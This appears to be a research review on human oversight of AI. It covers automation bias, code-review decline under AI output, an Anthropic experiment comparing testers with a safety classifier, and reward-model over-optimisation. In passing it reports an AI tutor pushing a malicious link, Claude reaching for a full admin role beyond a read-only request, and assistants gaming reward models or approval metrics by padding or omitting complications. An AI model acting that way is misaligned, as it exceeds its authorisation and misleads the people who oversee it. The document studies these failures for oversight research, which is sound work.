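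We can learn little about how well a person and an AI could decide together from their individual accuracy alone. Two reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time can't correct each other's mistakes if they are wrong on the same cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly compared the accuracy of people and language models, and have paid less attention to how their errors are distributed.

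### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Xu and colleagues tested for it using 191 questions on which the model had been least confident. They showed a new group of 46 participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, before the participants gave their own. On the 122 questions reserved for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7.

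Most of this improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On questions the model had answered wrongly, their accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

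The 61 per cent overstates the harm, because many of these participants would have been wrong anyway, and average accuracy did not fall even on the questions where the model was wrong. But the advice did do harm on 15 of the 191 questions, where both suggestions were wrong and most advised participants answered incorrectly, although most unadvised participants had been right. Some of these questions were matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funnier, and others were tedious logic problems in which a suggestion offered a shortcut. On 24 other questions, a correct suggestion helped the majority reach the right answer. Each participant answered only about 18 questions, so the experiment did not test how checking declines over a long session.

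### Ignoring good advice

People can also give good advice too little weight, which is known as under-reliance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading model, of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 70 per cent of the statements given a 70 per cent probability were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

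Someone who follows an estimate of x will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who gave the right weight to the estimate and to their own knowledge would do at least as well on average. The participants did worse than this whenever the estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent. They improved on the estimate when it was near 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, where following the estimate is no better than guessing, they were right 62 per cent of the time.

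Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the AI should decide alone when it is confident and that people should decide the rest. They tested this in a second stage, in which new participants each judged 40 statements under five arrangements. The table compares four of these arrangements with the AI deciding alone. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero for each statement the AI decided.

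| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

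In the first three rows, advice helped people but left them slightly below the AI alone, as in the meta-analyses. The methods in the last two rows achieve complementarity by beating both people and AI, and they take less than half as much human time as reviewing everything. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and AI. Showing people the estimate on the statements left to them added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

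The outlook for an insurer is better than the capacity calculations suggested, because an officer who stops reviewing claims on which the tool's confidence is high and reliable could handle more claims and make fewer mistakes. But this depends on the tool's confidence being calibrated, and the confidence of the model in the deception tasks was not.

The participants' main problem seems to have been overconfidence. Statements they called certainly false were true 29 per cent of the time. In an analysis that was not preregistered, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own judgement would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1. In an earlier study, however, Agarwal found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. Training that helps one group may therefore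 do little for the other.

People spent about 40 per cent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50 per cent likely to be true, but they still overrode its confident estimates too often. Their reduced effort seems to have had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgements.

Better models leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026 with web access, which was right 86.4 per cent of the time by itself. The best arrangement would send 13.9 per cent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people saw the new model's estimates and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. Nobody has tested these predictions with people. Of 20 apparent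 errors by the model that were checked, 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Why explanations do not reliably help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's recommendations, which is meant to help people see when to trust them, made no significant difference on average, and neither did stating the AI's confidence. One reason is that an AI can also give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, each of the two suggestions came with an explanation, though at most one could be right. Participants tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Every group saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they made this tendency better or worse.

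Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easier to check. In the questions about long stories, a suggestion could direct people to a passage they had missed, and individual accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 35 to 54 per cent, though there were only 16 of them. Pointing the officer to the disputed clause would likewise help her more than describing how the tool weighed the evidence. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. It is less clear how explaining the AI's reasoning would help people who overrate their own.

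Another approach is to ask people only about the parts of a question that are difficult for the AI. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into subtasks and refer the ones it had low confidence in to participants. This helped with factual questions that required several separate searches, but it failed on all 17 test questions about deception. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

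### Where people add something

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) draws on earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues. They argue that designers should identify a concrete source of complementarity between the person and the AI, such as different information or objectives, instead of assuming it exists.

Private information is the simplest case. If a claimant tells the officer on the phone that the broken window belongs to a neighbour, the officer knows something that isn't in the file, and she is likely to be right to override the tool, however accurate it usually is. This advantage can disappear if the insurer gives the tool a transcript of the call.

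People and AI can also notice different things in the same material. In the Hidden Agenda conversations, the participants caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address. The model caught suspicious links that the participants missed. In business decisions, people and AI together can outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who used a language model's recommendations to decide how much stock to order scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, the model alone and people without it. All three arrangements also used a conventional stock-planning algorithm.

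Keeping a person involved to handle unusual cases does not necessarily improve decisions. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues tested people on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had been trained on. People working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone. An unfamiliar case is a reason to doubt the tool, but a person will improve the decision only if their own judgment of the case is better than the tool's advice.

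People sometimes disagree about what a good decision is. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that the choice between automation and collaboration should depend partly on what the people affected value. Patients may want a doctor or nurse even if an AI could diagnose them more accurately, and parents may want to read the bedtime story themselves. In the claims office, a comparable question is whether to pay a bereaved customer whose policy lapsed two days before the accident. The override arithmetic doesn't apply here because there is no agreed right answer. If the insurer wants a person to make such decisions, it will still need that person's time even if the tool becomes more accurate.

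## What happens to human review when AI output grows?

When an AI system produces more work than people can read, reviewers tend to approve more of it without comment or rely on automatic checks instead. Review gets worse as the number of cases rises, whereas the capacity calculations assumed that a reviewer works equally well on every case. How much this matters depends on how many faults reviewers were catching before and how well automatic checks replace human review.

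### Why reviewers miss more

Careful reading is less rewarding when a system is good, because faults are rare. If 1 action in 100 is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99 per cent of the time and seldom notices a problem. In 1,000 actions, a careful reviewer who catches 9 of the 10 faults but also stops 1 per cent of the good actions raises about 10 false alarms.

Repetition makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to explain "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. People tend to make routine decisions using quick rules of thumb, and they find it hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task. Each request from an agent also interrupts the user's own work.

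Reviewers also lose context when they no longer do the work themselves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits for their agents, planned tasks with them and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched the agents work. One developer who wanted only to change a font size first spent a long time understanding the code, because an agent had written it.

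The developers felt they had to review all of the code again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts. If a change takes 10 minutes to read and needs three rounds of correction, the reviewer spends 40 minutes reading it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most were experienced programmers, so the researchers expect other users to find oversight harder.

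Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to judge the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when it fails. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they saved little time. Because the participants were still learning, the results apply more to future reviewers than to experienced ones.

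Breaks and shorter shifts may help with tiredness, but they can't restore a developer's knowledge of code that someone else wrote. Developers need to spend time working on the code to regain that knowledge, and the agent was meant to save them that time.

### When more referrals catch fewer faults

Because of these effects, sending a reviewer more work can make a system less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are faulty. The agent's software ranks the actions by how suspicious they look, and the employer decides how far down the list the reviewer should read. A reviewer who reads up to 100 actions a day catches 90 per cent of the faults among them. A reviewer who reads more than 100 has less attention for each one, and the share of faults caught falls to 90/n, where n is the number of actions read.

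| Actions sent to the reviewer | Faults among them | Share of those faults caught | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 200 | 9 | 45% | 4.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 0.9 |

Reviewing every action catches one-eighth as many faults as reviewing only the 100 most suspicious ones. It also leaves a misleading record, because the reviewer has approved about nine faulty actions. If the reviewer checks only those 100, about three faults still get through, but two of them are in actions that aren't recorded as checked.

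When more than 100 actions are referred, the number of faults caught is 90 times the proportion of referred actions that are faulty. Referring another action then helps only if it is more likely to be faulty than the average action already referred. Because the most suspicious actions are referred first, each extra one is probably less likely to be faulty than that average, so the best number to refer is 100.

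The result depends on how steeply attention declines. If the reviewer could still catch more than 72 per cent of faults while reading all 1,000 actions, sending everything would be better. The result also depends on the ranking. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 100 actions would contain one fault on average and the reviewer would catch 0.9, the same as when reading all 1,000. This could happen in practice, because the model's confidence was no better than chance in the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues tested.

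A referral rule that allowed for fatigue would depend on how many cases the reviewer had already seen that day and how doubtful the next one looked. An employer setting such a rule would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers' attention declines, since the 90/n curve is only an assumption.

### A company that doubled its output per developer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which another developer traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

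He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Developers started at different times, so this staggered difference-in-differences design helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affected the whole company. The main analysis used the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, including 113 who never used the tools, according to the usage logs.

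The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They are less sure of the exact size of the effect because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

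Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The kind of review pull requests received also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
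| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before because there were three times as many. But the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while roughly doubling the number they approved without commenting. If comments are a fair sign of close reading, each reviewer's capacity for it hardly changed. Some of the approvals without comments may have followed a careful reading, but the data can't show how many.

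He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for the size of the change. After the new target, the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the final decision and drew about 9 per cent more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably wasn't due to extra rework. It may partly reflect complexity that the comparison could not measure.

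The company eventually shortened its delays by letting some work skip human review. The 90th-percentile time from a developer's first saved change to the merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. In terms of the queueing model, the company reduced arrivals to human review because the reviewers were not getting faster.

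Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. However, growth in other work can hide an increase in reverts, and reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the bug fixes addressed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. Their data also did not cover service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain.

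The revert rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or because the human reviews had not prevented many reverts. Some faults may also take longer to appear.

This is strong evidence that a company can keep increasing its output after its reviewers have reached their limit, if it accepts less human review. It is weaker evidence about AI's general effect on review, because the review figures come from one company without a comparison group. That company also had many new projects, a public target and unlimited budgets for AI tools. Gains were small and statistically uncertain in code repositories created before 2022, so firms with mostly older software may not see the same increase in output or pressure on reviewers.

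### Who reviews AI-written code on GitHub

Public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, show a similar lack of visible human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review and 23 per cent were reviewed only by other AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the other 16 per cent.

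In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of those written by agents and 30.8 per cent of those written by humans. This comparison does not suggest that people neglect AI-written code in particular, as the figures above seem to. The content of their comments differed more. About 26 per cent of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as asking it to fix an error, compared with under 2 per cent on human work. Counting comments may therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the code.

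*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of AI-written pull requests but separated those opened by people working with AI from those opened by automated accounts. Among merged pull requests from people using AI, 79 per cent had no comment or review from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8 per cent of merged pull requests written without AI. Pull requests from automated accounts almost always received a human response, and nearly half were rejected.

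One explanation is that a person who submits AI-written code has already checked it. In that case a human did review the code, but the project lost the second opinion it would normally get. Contributors who had written none of the project's existing code received the least scrutiny. About 87 per cent of their merged AI-assisted pull requests got no outside human feedback. Gao and colleagues suspect many of these were easy tasks but did not test this.

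Duma and colleagues found no visible human reviewer for 69 per cent of human-written pull requests, while Gao and colleagues report 19.8 per cent for merged human-written ones. The two studies used different samples and counted feedback differently, and people can inspect code without leaving a comment. The comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than the overall percentages. Neither study measured whether the reviews found faults.

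### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

Anthropic tested this more directly with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask for permission before running many commands (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the command shown in one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

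Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, and it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

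Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many may never have read individual requests closely. The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who saw it late may already have been faster or less careful workers.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, which may have made them less careful than developers protecting their own code. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Without that figure, the share of dangerous commands it caught is hard to interpret, because a program that blocked every command would have caught all of them.

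Usage data also suggest that people pay little attention to individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 3 per cent of these requests but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. The gap does not measure attention alone, because most single commands are probably safe and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan gives the user more to judge than a single command does. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before showing the related changes together.

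Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

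On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier lets actions proceed unless they seem irreversible, destructive or directed at something outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

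Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use automatic approval submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. But many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so the classifier would not replace any human review for those users.

### Should AI take over review?

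Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human code review should end, at least for routine code. Review has traditionally served to find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep a team informed, and he argues that agents can now do all of this at lower cost. They can read the whole project, run the tests and write explanations on request, and they don't get tired.

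Monperrus then argues that having AI write code while people must review all of it is a dead end. Reviewers can't keep up, so they approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests, and their review delays the work without giving the company much protection. He would have an independent agent review most changes. People would step in when the agent was uncertain or the change was risky, for example if it affected the basic design or a regulated system.

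The evidence for Monperrus's second argument is better than for his first. He predicts a bottleneck followed by more superficial review, which fits what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. But to show that agents are capable reviewers, Monperrus relies partly on their rapid progress on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported faults in software. Fixing a known fault is easier to verify than finding one that nobody has reported. Monperrus also cites studies of automated review, but presents no new data.

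Mitchell and colleagues agree that people often approve AI actions without examining them, but conclude that companies should make human review work better. They propose asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, giving them regular breaks, and having them do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. They would also plant known faults in the output to check whether reviewers still catch them. Automatic checks would handle properties that need no judgement.

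These measures reduce the number of cases a person can cover, because breaks and unaided practice take time. Their paper, like Monperrus's, is a position paper, and it does not test whether the measures together would improve review enough to justify the lost time. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier.

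Both proposals would reserve human attention for the decisions that most need it, but they differ most over routine work. Monperrus would let an agent approve it, while Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who stop examining it will be unprepared for difficult cases.

### Shared mistakes

An AI reviewer adds little protection if it misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 10 of every 100 faults, about one fault gets past both when their misses are independent, but all 10 do when they miss the same faults.

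Monperrus acknowledges this problem, which is most likely when one family of models both writes and reviews the code. He suggests requiring several different models to agree and adding specialised reviewers for security. But different models can still share weaknesses, and he does not measure how far their errors overlap. Tests don't necessarily solve the problem either. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants and writes its own tests, the code may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

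People can also make the same mistakes as AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. They would have stopped about 16, based on their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

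That result applies to inattentive people judging one command at a time. A developer who knows the project might catch different faults, especially ones that depend on something the AI has not been told. A company could test this by planting faults and checking how many of the same set its people and its AI reviewers catch, alone and together.

### Who sets the standard

Someone has to decide what counts as a fault before an AI reviewer can check for it. Anthropic chose which kinds of action its classifier should block, and organisations can add their own rules. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because it went far beyond the request.

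Automatic review saves human time because people write a rule once instead of reviewing every case. But a classifier that compares actions with requests can't help much if the request is a mistake or leaves out a requirement that everyone in the office takes for granted. Monperrus accepts that people should still judge changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. Those changes may be hard to recognise, because an agent is unlikely to report that a requirement is missing if it was never given that requirement.

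Standards for the review process also matter. The software company's target counted merged pull requests regardless of how closely, if at all, a person had read the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise the balance between human and automatic review will shift with the workload.

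A company could also judge its agents by how often people approve their work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this would reward output that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out complications. The risk grows as reviewers tire, because their approval is then a weaker sign of good work.

### Who answers for the result

Laws and company rules often assume that a named person made a decision and can answer for it. Monperrus recognises that automatic approval leaves a gap in this accountability, and he would keep human approval where someone must bear legal responsibility. For other changes, he would rely on the rules that already govern automatic quality checks and have people handle the cases that agents refer to them.

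Putting a person's name on every approval does not give them more time to review. Reviewers who had no time to understand a change may be blamed for a fault they had little chance of finding. But under better conditions, responsibility can improve review. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

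Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. The test would apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most new code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or software and question the team about it for up to about 90 minutes. The team would have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had corrected the problem.

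Because the auditors would examine only a sample, the cost would not have to grow in step with the amount of code. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal is difficult in practice because auditors need enough expertise to judge the answers and several months of access to the company. A team could also pass despite having missed a fault, since the audit tests what people understand about the work and does not repeat the review.

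## How far can human feedback train an assistant for work people cannot easily judge?

Training can cheaply reduce the number of faults reviewers have to catch, as long as raters can recognise the better answer. When work is harder to judge, a developer gets fewer ratings for the same money, and more of them are wrong. Automatic tests have removed much of this problem in programming and mathematics. Elsewhere, researchers are trying to help people judge better, with modest success so far.

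### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant to write letters explaining why the insurer has refused a claim. The model drafts two letters about the same claim, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons.

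It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each letter a score. If g is the score of letter A minus the score of letter B, the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>)

If letter A scores one point higher than the other letter, the rater has a 73 per cent chance of preferring A. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score letters that no person has read.

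Finally, the developer optimises the assistant against the reward model. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant drafts n letters and the insurer sends the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, so that it writes high-scoring letters more often. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

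average score − κ × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values, and κ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model learned from ordinary letters, and its scores become less reliable as the assistant's letters become less ordinary. For example, if raters tended to choose longer letters because those letters explained more, the reward model might simply reward length, and the assistant would learn to pad its letters.

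### Too few judgements, or wrong ones

A developer with 1,000 hours of raters' time can collect 60,000 labels if each comparison takes a minute. If each comparison takes an hour because raters must first read a disputed injury file, the developer can collect 1,000. If each takes a specialist an eight-hour day, the total falls to 125. This shortage is at least easy to see, and the developer can ease it by spending more money, as long as there are enough specialists to hire.

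Wrong labels are harder to notice, and collecting more labels may make things worse, because extra raters cancel out scattered mistakes but reinforce a mistake that most people make. Suppose each rater is right 80 per cent of the time and raters make their mistakes independently. The majority of three raters will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 99 per cent. Now suppose a persuasive but false assessment in the comparison lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 per cent. The majority of three will then be right about 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 25 per cent.

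*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research tasks are hard to evaluate because people make systematic errors in judging them. It cites whole scientific fields that rejected well-supported ideas or spent huge effort on unproductive ones. Science has generally recovered from such errors, but more slowly where hypotheses are hard to verify. The paper warns that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a harmful AI system before anyone discovers the mistake.

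Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If half of them want a sympathetic refusal letter and half want a brief one, a single score has to favour one group or reward a compromise neither asked for. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that treats such disagreement as a voting problem. Some of that research proves that, under certain conditions, common training methods break rules people would expect of a fair vote.

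### Optimising against an imperfect prediction

Even with accurate labels, a reward model is only an approximation, and optimising too hard against it can make the assistant worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against those models, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

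For best-of-n selection, the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The constant α describes how quickly the reward rises at first, and β how quickly errors in the smaller reward model use up the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. When d reaches 10, it is back at zero, which is no better than the starting model, although the smaller reward model's own score has kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), and both the gain and the decline took more divergence to appear.

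The values 1 and 0.1 are illustrative. Gao and colleagues chose from up to 60,000 answers at a time, which corresponds to a d of about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers. They still saw true reward rise and then fall within their range because some of their reward models had less favourable constants.

More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted labels little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. By this standard, the developer's 1,000 one-hour labels would be almost useless, though models newer than the GPT-3 series used in the experiment might need fewer.

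Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, which is d<sup>2</sup> in the earlier notation. They compare training to picking the best of many candidates whose quality varies at random. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Since M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, they run into the same diminishing returns. The formula also gives a rule for the penalty: the allowed divergence should grow in step with log M, because a smaller allowance wastes information and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

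The researchers tested their formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of human raters. The formula fitted the peak reward closely, and much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the data did not show which of the two was better.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the gain from 60,000 labels would be only about a quarter larger than the gain from 1,000 labels of the same quality. It could then be worth spending an hour on each label to avoid errors. This estimate is rough, because the fitted curves include an added constant and 1,000 labels may fall below the threshold Gao and colleagues found. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

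Their results provide little evidence about the more harmful kind of wrong label, which occurs when a persuasive wrong answer fools a group of people. In one test, they randomly reversed about a third of the labels, and the gain still grew in much the same way, but random errors partly cancel out. In both experiments, the gold model supplied the labels and also defined the truth, so a persuasive wrong answer could not fool it.

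Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning describes this over-optimisation well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

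### Labels from AI and rewards from tests

Developers now need far fewer human labels per training example, partly because AI models can compare answers. People write down principles, and a model picks which of two answers follows them better. Huang and colleagues describe how Anthropic used this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to supply the reward in training. The insurer could write "never imply that a claimant has lied" once and have a model apply the rule to a million pairs of letters.

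Raters could then spend their 1,000 hours checking a random sample of the AI's labels. If they took an hour over each and agreed with 90 per cent of them, the developer would know the overall rate of agreement to within about two percentage points, however many labels the AI produced. The sample would not reveal errors that the raters and the AI both made. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also say in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI labels can be unreliable and easy to exploit, and that attempts to fix this often bring human experts back to write marking schemes and select data.

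For some tasks, a program can check the model's work, and the result of the check determines the model's reward. The program can run code against tests, compare a number with the known solution, or verify every step of a formal proof. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which learned from such checks to plan, reflect on its work and correct its own mistakes, with only a modest amount of training data.

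The supply of human labels no longer limits training on tasks that a program can check. Elasky and colleagues observe that models now rival the best people on such tasks but lag behind in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Training for that kind of work still relies heavily on expert labels and AI ratings. In insurance claims work, a program can check that a payment matches the policy's schedule, but not that a letter to a bereaved customer is considerate.

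People also decide what the program checks. They write, or at least approve, the tests, and they choose the statement a proof has to establish. If the tests omit a requirement, training on them does not teach the assistant to meet it.

### Breaking work into parts and criticising it

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot judge well on their own. Dario Amodei and colleagues named it a major problem in AI safety in 2016, before large language models existed. Some researchers use the term for anything that makes human oversight more efficient, while others, including Mai and colleagues, reserve it for supervising systems more capable than people.

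In iterated amplification, an early proposal, people split a hard problem into easier ones that weak AI systems can solve, and the combined solutions are used to train a stronger system. People find it difficult to split complex tasks, so Mai and colleagues propose training a model to do it and having a human-level AI judge the parts. They have not tested the assumption that the whole will be sound if each part is.

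They show how the assumption could fail with an assistant that books dinner for a group. It has to ask for each person's preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone and reserve a table. A judge might approve the code for each step. But if the assistant combined the steps badly, it could book a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned before working out which one suited everyone.

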